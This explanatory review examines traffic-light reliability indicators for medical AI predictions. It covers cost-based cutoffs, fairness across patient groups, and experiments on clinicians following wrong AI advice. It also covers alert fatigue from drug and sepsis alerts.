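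When the cutoff is based on costs, little is lost by misjudging a patient close to it. If the cutoff is a 2.5% chance of error, reviewing and not reviewing a patient at 2.5% have the same expected cost. Reviewing a patient at 2.4% by mistake wastes only 0.04 of the cost of a review. A percentile cutoff doesn't guarantee such small losses, because it could fall where the chance of error is 0.1% or 10%.

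More information is lost within a band, because every score in it gets the same colour. A nurse with time to see only one of two amber patients can't tell from the colour which prediction has the 26% chance of error. Showing the number beside the colour or sorting the list by it would solve this. The software could stop a light from flickering by changing its colour only when the score has passed the cutoff by a set margin.

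### Why cutoffs drift

Whether a zone meets targets such as those in SA-ROC depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a rule-in zone contains half of all women with cancer and one in 60 healthy women. In a dataset where 40% of women have cancer, like that of Kim and colleagues, 95% of the women in this zone have cancer. In a screening programme where 1% have cancer, only 23% of the women in the zone do. When Kim and colleagues simulated cancer rates from 1% to 40%, the two products responded very differently, so an adjustment that suits one product could be wrong for another.

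The mix of cases can change as well. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025 preprint; journal version 2026) introduced TRUECAM, a system that sorts lung cancers into two types from microscope slides. It uses conformal prediction to give a set of possible types, and abstains when the set contains both. Zhang and colleagues aimed for sets that contained the true answer 95% of the time, then mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers. Without a filter for these cases, the figure fell to 47.8%. This is about half of 95%, as expected when neither possible answer is right for half of the patients. A filter can help, but one strict enough to catch 99% of the other cancers also rejected 39% of the lung cancers.

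Changing the cutoffs won't help when the model no longer ranks patients well. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose area under the curve was only 0.60 in 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised the area under the curve to 0.75.

The burden of a review can also change: if it doubles at night because fewer staff are on duty, the cutoff rises from 2.5% to 5%. Successful care can also make a good model look inaccurate, because when nurses respond to a high predicted risk and prevent the deterioration, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

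A hospital therefore needs to recalculate its cutoffs from recent local cases. With a model that predicts deterioration, staff can see within a day or so which green predictions were wrong. A missed cancer may take years to appear, so a screening programme would also have to review a random sample of its green cases.

### One cutoff across several groups

A cutoff that works on average can fail a group of patients. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets by raising the confidence cutoff below which models abstained. They chose datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading clues. In one, with 156,848 chest X-rays, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices. It does badly on patients who have the fluid but no device, who are the most likely to be untreated.

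Raising the cutoff improved average accuracy on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell on the X-rays and two other datasets, and fell steadily on a set of celebrity photographs. On a language task, accepting only the most confident half of the predictions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups widened.

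An invented example shows how this can happen.

| | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no device | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60% → 50% |
| Everyone else | 810 | 90 | 700 | 20 | 90% → 97% |
| All patients | 870 | 130 | 720 | 40 | 87% → 95% |

In the first group, the model is confident about many of its wrong answers because it treats a missing tube as good evidence of a healthy lung. The cutoff therefore removes more of that group's correct answers than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, raising the cutoff steadily lowers accuracy in any group where the model is wrong more than half the time before a cutoff is applied.

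Unlike race or sex, these groups are defined partly by the diagnosis. A doctor can't know in advance that a patient belongs to "fluid, no device", so a traffic light can't use a separate cutoff for that group. The problem has to be addressed in training instead. Jones and colleagues retrained the models to reduce the error in whichever group had the highest error. Raising the cutoff then improved accuracy in the worst groups too, although a small shortfall remained on the X-rays. This training requires group labels, which hospitals don't always have.

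Zhang and colleagues report that TRUECAM improved fairness, but the improvement did not come from abstention. With a 95% target, one version abstained on about 15 patients and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4. They measured the gap in accuracy between racial groups with abstention switched off, and it was 38% smaller than with the ordinary model on one dataset and 78% smaller on another. Those gains came from a better model, which the researchers had trained to recognise unfamiliar images and to ignore uninformative parts of each slide.

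With abstention switched on, the study compared the average size of the prediction sets, which shows how often the system abstains. The gap between racial groups shrank by 42% and 27% on the two datasets, and the gap between men and women by 52% and 73%. Neither comparison measures each group's error rate among accepted cases, where Jones and colleagues found the harm. The first dataset had only 189 patients for these comparisons, so the smaller racial groups probably had very few members. The two studies are compatible because both found smaller gaps after improving the model itself.

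### Should each group have its own cutoff?

The cost formula applies to the chance of error, not the score, so groups need separate cutoffs when the same score corresponds to different error rates. Suppose a certainty score of 0.90 corresponds to a 2% error rate in one group and 6% in another. With a single cutoff at 0.90, people in the second group would get green lights for predictions that are three times as likely to be wrong as first-group predictions with the same score. To keep everyone's chance of error at or below 2.5%, the second group needs a higher cutoff.

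A hospital can get the same colours by converting the score into a chance of error separately for each group, then applying one limit of 2.5% to everyone. This is easier to defend because patients with the same chance of error get the same colour. It also rules out moving a cutoff just to give every group the same share of green lights.

The main objection to separate cutoffs for each group is practical, because error rates for small groups are as unreliable here as they are for a fairness light, so a small group's cutoff could move by chance. A stricter cutoff also sends more patients from a badly served group to review, which may mean longer waits. Jones and colleagues leave the harms of such unequal abstention to future work.

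Others object to using race at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work from 2020 that identified at least thirteen widely used clinical algorithms whose adjustments for race had harmed patients. A separate cutoff is a milder adjustment because it changes who gets a review but not the estimated risk. It would still give some patients with the same score different colours because of their recorded race. Using error rates for groups of clinically similar patients, as Modenesi and colleagues do, would avoid some of this problem.

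The value of review can also differ between groups. If a nurse rechecks the woman with pneumonia using the same pulse oximeter, the oxygen reading will probably be misleading again. If such a review catches only 20% of errors in patients like her, the formula raises the top of the green range from 2.5% to 10%, which would mean fewer checks for the patients the device misreads. It is better to use a different check. If an arterial blood sample costs three times as much as a repeat reading but catches 95% of the errors, it is worth taking when the chance of error is above 6.3%, and hers is at least 12%.

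## Does showing the AI's confidence stop clinicians following wrong advice?

A cutoff helps patients only if clinicians check the predictions marked with a warning colour and spend less time on the rest. Most experiments on this have used confidence scores or uncertainty maps, which give the same kind of information as a reliability light. So far, the experiments with clinicians offer no good evidence that such displays make them reject more wrong advice. In some, clinicians trusted the AI more or worked faster, but few compared how often clinicians followed wrong advice with and without the display.

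### Wrong advice pulls clinicians along

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they could decide which suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

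Errors like these can occur even when an AI helps on average. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of clinicians working with AI. In the largest, which randomised 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm weaker, because it comes from single studies or limited designs that can't show how large or lasting the effect is. In one trial in the review, wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

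Physicians may also fail to notice that an AI has become unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but made it perform worse over four blocks of ten recordings.

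| Block | Share of AI advice that was right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 0% |

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and all the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants agreed with it 42% of the time. They would have made some of those errors without the advice. But half of the participants also answered before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly. From the second block on, accuracy with the AI was lower than the accuracy of the first answers.

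Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Participants lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% may have made them doubt themselves instead of the AI. Answering before seeing the advice did not help either, as participants who did so scored 52% in the last block, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. That block also paired each sound with a picture from another recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, which may also have affected the scores.

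Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators as one remedy but did not test any. Participants in their first block must also have rejected some correct advice, because they scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found stronger evidence that doctors undervalue AI. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. Some physicians saw an AI prediction, and others saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test strip. The two were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. A good traffic-light indicator would have to correct under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

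### Confidence scores for skin lesions and blood cells

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis, an explanation and an indication of its confidence. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with its diagnosis alone. It was 73.2% when they also saw the explanation and the confidence, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

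The clinicians also rated their confidence in their own diagnoses. In the third phase, the average rating was 7.82 when the AI's confidence was high and 7.69 when it was low. This difference of 0.13 was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. In the second phase, when the AI's confidence was hidden, the average ratings for the same two groups of images already differed by 0.07. The display may therefore have added only about 0.06 of a point.

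Average trust ratings were almost the same for diagnoses the AI was confident about (6.95) and those it was uncertain about (6.96). A clinician who used the display as intended would have trusted the uncertain ones less.

When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time in the second phase and 67.9% in the third. The increase could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, but this interval makes a large protective effect unlikely. The figures combine the AI's confident and uncertain errors, so they could hide a drop in agreement with the uncertain ones. All the clinicians also went through the phases in the same order and saw the AI's confidence together with the explanations, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of either.

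In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the AI's classification and an uncertainty score. They chose three classifications that were right with low uncertainty, three that were wrong with high uncertainty, and three that were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses.

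In this result, experts who could see an uncertainty score still accepted errors, but we can't tell whether the score helped because nobody saw the images without scores. Without them, the experts might have accepted 20 of the 30 errors, or only five. There is also no breakdown of the 12 accepted errors by high and low uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% acceptance rate is wide, from about 23% to 59%, even before accounting for the same five people giving all the answers.

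### A map that raised trust

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed display in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*. Their AI outlines areas of tuberculosis in MRI scans of the spine, and a coloured map shows where the AI's confidence in the outline is low. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half of them with the map.

| Measure | Without the map | With the map |
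|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's outline (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

The study did not measure whether the physicians found and corrected more of the AI's errors. The shorter review time could mean that the map led them straight to the doubtful areas, or that they skipped areas that looked safe on the map.

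The quality ratings suggest that at least some of the extra trust did not depend on how good the outlines were. Physicians rated the outlines as better when they saw the map, even though the same AI drew all the outlines and the researchers balanced the two sets of scans. A third of the scans had poor outlines, for which a useful map should have lowered trust, but the published averages do not show whether it did.

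Duan and colleagues report that the map correctly marked the faulty area in 80% of obvious failures. That figure measures the accuracy of the map, not of the physicians.

### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

A hospital could also ask clinicians to judge each piece of advice themselves. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 case histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list included it.

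The question did not improve physicians' diagnoses. Those who had to answer it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, and the difference could be due to chance. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

They had difficulty telling whether a list contained the diagnosis. They believed it was on 87 of the 100 lists that contained it, but also on 64 of the 100 that didn't, so they detected only about a third of the wrong lists. Overall, they believed three-quarters of the lists were right, when only half were.

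Physicians got the diagnosis right in 54.5% of cases when they judged the AI's list correctly, and in 20.8% when they didn't. This doesn't prove that judging the AI well leads to better diagnoses, because someone who has already worked out that a patient has shingles can easily see whether shingles is on the list.

This experiment had no confidence score or warning, and Sakamoto and colleagues think this may explain the result. In an earlier drone simulation, people performed better when the system warned them that they were relying on it too much. The Japanese result is therefore better evidence against relying on clinicians' unaided judgement than against reliability lights.

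### Accepting more advice or judging it better

A reliability light is supposed to make clinicians accept an AI's right advice more often and its wrong advice less often. This is harder than making them agree with the AI more often overall, which may only mean that they are accepting more advice of every kind.

Experiments on explanations show that making people more willing to follow AI advice is easily confused with helping them tell right advice from wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations made the students more willing to follow all of the advice, which raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

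Such a general shift can still improve overall accuracy. If an AI is right in 750 of 1,000 cases, these effects would produce about 32 more correct diagnoses among those 750 and about 12 fewer among the other 250, a net gain of two percentage points. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could miss the extra harm from the AI's errors. With these figures, explanations raise overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time.

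Physicians reading chest X-rays showed a similar pattern. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment with 220 radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine. It compared two kinds of explanation for simulated AI advice. Local explanations point to the part of the image behind the advice, while global ones describe more generally how the AI reaches its conclusions.

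| AI advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference for wrong advice is small and may be due to chance. But physicians accepted advice with local explanations more quickly whether it was right or wrong, which again suggests a general shift toward accepting advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was very low with either kind of explanation.

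These two experiments compared explanations, and confidence scores could have different effects. An explanation can be as persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. A good confidence score is lower on average for wrong diagnoses, so it could improve people's judgement if they use it.

### Percentages and frequencies with lay participants

In one experiment, only one kind of confidence display clearly affected how people without medical training used the AI. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people, mostly young and well educated, to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 12 of the 15 cases.

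The researchers assigned each participant to one of four displays, which showed no confidence score, the AI's raw percentage, a recalibrated percentage, or the recalibrated figure as a frequency. For one lesion, participants in the frequency group read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign, and that 51 of those 72 were benign. The table covers the cases in which the AI was wrong and had disagreed with the participant's first answer.

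| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence score | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Recalibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance, and with about 20 decisions per display, the study could have missed a large effect. Still, there is no sign that any of the displays reduced over-reliance.

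The frequencies were, however, the only display that led people to switch to the AI's answer more often when it was more confident. With either percentage display, how often people switched was unrelated to the AI's confidence.

Participants used the frequencies sensibly and still followed the errors. A likely reason is that the AI was confident about some of them. It called one melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had first judged it to be cancer. Its other two errors had raw confidences of 82% and 64%. Three of its correct predictions, on lesions that most participants had misjudged, had raw confidences of 76%, 79% and 82%. Anyone who trusted the AI more when its confidence was higher would have accepted the error at 94% more readily than those three correct predictions.

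Clinicians may respond differently. These participants were right only 53% of the time without the AI, so they had little knowledge to challenge it with, and it was often reasonable for them to defer to an AI that was 80% accurate. A dermatologist has better grounds to reject a confident error, but the clinicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues still agreed with most of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

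### The AI's record on similar cases

Another approach is to tell people how often the AI has been right in cases like the current one. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on an experiment with 272 participants. They report that showing the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

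None of this evidence appears to come from clinicians. The underlying experiment seems to be the one in Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Predictions*, which has the same number of participants and shares most of its authors. The researchers recruited American adults online and asked them to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They chose this task partly because it needs no expert knowledge. One group worked without AI, and the others saw one of these displays:

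- the AI's prediction alone
- the prediction, after a statement that the AI was 80% accurate
- the prediction with the AI's confidence in it
- the prediction with the AI's accuracy for similar people, and its overall accuracy of 80%

The researchers found similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. The tree grouped people by features in the data, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for that person's group.

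Behzad and colleagues found that the confidence score and the AI's record on similar cases both helped people judge when to trust the AI, with the record seeming slightly better. They also found that any information about performance improved decisions compared with no feedback. This is hard to reconcile with the later report that overall accuracy did not help, so it is unclear whether stating overall accuracy is useful.

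The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 main cases, and the researchers chose four of those because the display would be misleading. In these four, the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both above 80%. The two figures could differ, but neither showed that the AI was less reliable than usual. If participants followed the AI's wrong advice less often when shown its accuracy for similar people, they may have found that figure less persuasive than a confidence score, rather than learning from it that the AI was likely to be wrong.

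After every decision, including those in ten practice cases, participants also learned whether they had been right. *Beyond Confidence Scores* notes that they made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI, and suggests that people learn when to trust it through exposure. In hospitals, feedback is slower and less complete.

The idea is still worth testing with clinicians because a record of outcomes is easy to check and understand. For the woman with pneumonia, the screen could show "Of 200 similar patients given a risk of 10% to 15%, 40 deteriorated." The doctor could then see that 12% is probably too low, which an amber light alone would not show. The hospital would need to calculate the record from patients who were not in the model's training data. The income model was right for 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of new people, so a record based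 on the training data would have overstated its accuracy.

Similarity can also be misleading. If the 200 patients were similar in age and vital signs but few of them had a transplanted kidney, the record would be a poor guide for a patient who had one.

### Confident errors with a green light

The green light and the 12% come from the same model and data, so an error like the pulse oximeter's can affect the 12% and still leave the light green. A nurse worried about the woman with pneumonia might mistake the green light for a second opinion supporting the 12%.

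In general, a green light gives people a reason to check less. This is sensible for most predictions if green ones are usually right, but it leaves the errors among them with less protection than they would have had without a light. The overall effect depends on how many errors are green:

wrong advice followed = *g* × *F*green + (1 − *g*) × *F*red

Here *g* is the share of errors shown with a green light, *F*green is the share of those errors that clinicians follow, and *F*red is the share they follow of errors shown with a red light. In an invented example with only two colours, clinicians follow 40% of errors when no light is shown, 60% of those with a green light and 15% of those with a red one.

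| Share of errors with a green light | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 49% |

In this example, the light does more harm than having no light if more than 56% of errors are green. That could happen with a real score, since the formula that Yu and colleagues tested on intensive care patients failed to flag 141 of 222 errors (64%). The uncertainty score of Duan and colleagues flagged 84.3% of unreliable outlines, so only about 16% would be green. Even with that score, about one in ten outlines without a warning was unreliable. Clinicians would also still follow more of the green errors than they would without a light.

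The most important measure is how often clinicians follow a confident error with the display and without it. The blood-cell study comes closest to measuring this in experts, because half of its wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores. After giving their first answers, the experts saw an explanation of the uncertainty and said whether it changed their confidence in the classification. Their confidence tended to fall when a wrong classification had high uncertainty, but the results were mixed when it had low uncertainty, and confidence rose in four responses. In all four, the experts said that the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt, which seems to have reassured them that the AI had accounted for those reasons.

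Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found more direct signs of harm in an online experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores increased their trust but led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. When scores were low, they agreed with the AI less and took longer to make a diagnosis. This suggests that clinicians respond to the scores, in which case a high score on a wrong prediction would be dangerous. The dermatology study suggests otherwise, since its clinicians trusted confident and uncertain diagnoses equally. If clinicians ignore the score, showing high confidence in a wrong prediction does little extra harm, but they also get little benefit from a correct warning.

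Less experienced clinicians may be the most likely to follow wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often. In the spinal tuberculosis study, the map raised trust by 0.9 points among residents and 0.4 points among the most senior physicians. But the study had only three physicians at each level, so this difference may reflect a few individuals.

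### From percentages and maps to three colours

No published trial appears to have shown clinicians a green, amber or red light for the reliability of each AI prediction and measured how often they followed right and wrong advice. The results for percentages and maps may not apply to traffic lights. A clinician who sees "82% confident" has to decide whether that is high enough, whereas the designer of a traffic light has already set the threshold for green. Colours are easier to understand, so clinicians might use them more than the lay participants used percentages. Both correct warnings and false greens would then have more influence on clinicians' decisions. Clinicians might also stop responding to amber and red if they saw them too often.

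A colour also leaves out detail that could help a clinician check the prediction. The map for spinal tuberculosis shows which part of an outline to look at again. The method of Wang and colleagues divides a prediction's uncertainty among the patient's features. In one of their examples, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The prediction's uncertainty score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker". An oncologist pointed out that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. A red light alone would not have shown the oncologist which entry to question. The blood-cell experiment recorded changes in experts' confidence after they saw such details, but not whether they changed their answers.

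## When do clinicians stop heeding amber and red?

Staff have little reason to respond to a red light that is usually wrong, and this can happen even if the light detects errors fairly well. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 50 of them are wrong. The light turns red for 30 of these errors and for 95 of the 950 correct predictions. Staff see 125 red lights, of which 24% mark errors. The other 20 errors are among the 875 predictions without a red light, an error rate of 2.3%.

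This light flags 60% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones. The table shows the results for the same light with more and less accurate models.

| Wrong predictions per 1,000 | Red lights | Reds that mark a real error | Error rate without a red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 150 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 125 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 110 | 11% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 105 | 6% | 0.4% |

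As a model improves, a smaller share of its red lights mark actual errors. Suppose a hospital cuts its model's errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000 predictions, while the light still marks 60% of errors and 10% of correct predictions red. The number of reds falls only from 125 to 105, because most of them mark correct predictions, and the share that mark errors falls from 24% to about 6%. To keep that share at 24%, the light would have to mark only about 2% of correct predictions red.

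A red light can justify a check even when only 6% of the predictions it marks are wrong. If a check is worth the effort whenever the chance of error is above 2.5%, staff should check all 105 red predictions, but 99 of those checks would find nothing wrong. Experience with other hospital alerts suggests that many staff would stop checking.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors when an order might cause an allergic reaction, an overdose or a harmful interaction with another drug. Doctors can override most of these alerts by confirming the order. A 2006 review of 17 papers, reprinted in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The rates have stayed high since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports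 that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and cites other recent studies with rates of 91% to 96%.

Many of these overrides are sensible. In two studies covered by the 2006 review, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false. In one of these studies, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant, or the doctor was already dealing with the problem.

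A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are ignoring important warnings. The danger is that they will dismiss the few important warnings along with the many unimportant ones.

### Does ranking alerts by severity help?

If doctors can see which alerts matter most, they may take those more seriously. The best-known study of this, by Paterno and colleagues in 2009, compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software ranked alerts by severity, but only 34% at the hospital whose software did not.

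The 100% acceptance rate may mean that the software blocked doctors from overriding those alerts. The comparison also covers only two hospitals, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

Other results are mixed. At one hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of less serious ones, but the corresponding rates for drug interaction alerts were 85% and 93%. A later study by van der Sijs added a level of seriousness to the text of alerts. Doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts.

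The highest warning level loses its value if it covers too many cases. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Almost half of the alerts were for a single combination of two types of blood thinner. A red light could likewise lose its value if one common feature, such as a missing blood test, triggered it for half the patients on a ward.

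### Too many warnings or too many false ones

Staff may stop responding to warnings because they don't have time for them all, or because they have learned that the warnings are usually wrong. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined both possibilities in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Together, the clinicians had received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccines and diabetes tests.

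Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. They used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not judge more than a million alerts by hand. Acceptance did not clearly vary with how many patients or visits a clinician had.

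These are associations, and the first could arise without fatigue. A doctor with time for only one reminder per visit accepts a third of them if there are three and a quarter if there are four. That is a 25% drop, close to the one observed, even though the doctor is just as willing to respond.

It is less clear whether people stop responding to a warning simply because they have seen it for a long time. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline in this study. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

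Too many warnings and too many false warnings need different remedies. A ward with 40 red lights a day, 30 of them correct, has a workload problem, and it could add staff or combine warnings about the same patient. A ward that gets two reds a week, usually both false, needs a more accurate indicator, because staff have time to check the warnings but little reason to.

### Sepsis alerts had both problems

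The Epic Sepsis Model produced many alerts, and most were false. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, analysed 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's score reached the alert level in 6,971 of them, and about 12% of these patients had sepsis. The absence of an alert offered little reassurance, because 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

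Many correct alerts were also redundant. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. The study concluded that the model created a large burden of alert fatigue, but this was based on the number of alerts. It did not measure whether staff ignored them.

Epic, the model's maker, had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers attribute the difference to how they and Epic, which had used billing codes, defined sepsis and its onset.

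Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. For each system, they chose the cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
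|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

At the same sensitivity, the first version's alerts were right for only 7% to 14% of patients, so the new version was a clear improvement. In the table, the model ranked patients best and had the fewest false alarms at MetroHealth, but its alerts were right less often there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer.

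These percentages count each patient once, while the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If every score above the cutoff triggered an alert, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues estimated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce their number, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. A hospital that reports how often its red lights are right should therefore say whether it counts patients or individual predictions.

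### Alarms with a middle level

The closest precedent for a graded reliability light is the likelihood alarm, which uses several levels to show how likely it is that something is wrong. In a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The graded display could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load, but only four people took part.

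Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk later tested 44 students in a simulated chemical plant (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). The students decided whether to repair possibly faulty containers while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. They had five seconds for each decision and no information except the alarm's colour. All three versions of the alarm warned about 68 of 100 containers but divided the warnings into different numbers of levels.

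| Alarm | Colour | Warnings that were right | Warnings the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two warning levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three warning levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The middle level made students respond to every red light, because the doubtful warnings had moved to yellow. It also roughly halved unnecessary repairs. But the students did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. With two warning levels, about 14 of the faulty containers had a red light and 15 had a yellow one, and students ignored three-quarters of the yellow lights.

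With three warning levels, students treated yellow almost like green and usually treated amber like red. They may have reduced the four colours to a choice between acting and not acting. *Do we really need more stages?* tested this by adding an alarm with a single, stricter cutoff. This alarm missed more faults than the others did, but people who used it missed the fewest because they acted on every warning. So a stricter cutoff can get people to respond to red again without a middle colour.

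On a ward, staff can usually examine the patient before deciding. An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey similarly let some participants look at the raw data first. The experiment had only one amber level between green and red. Those participants checked 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of reds, and acted on the other reds without checking. The checks were quick and always settled the question, which is rarely true in medicine.

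The faults were also far more common than errors are likely to be with a good medical model. About 30% of the containers were faulty, which made it possible for 88% of reds to be right. In the opening example, 5% of predictions are wrong and the light catches 30 of those errors. For 88% of its reds to be right, it could mark only about four of the 950 correct predictions red.

### Pop-up alerts and passive colours

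Override rates for drug alerts are a poor predictor of how often staff would ignore a coloured light beside a prediction. A drug alert usually interrupts the doctor, who has to respond before finishing the order, while the light doesn't interrupt anyone.

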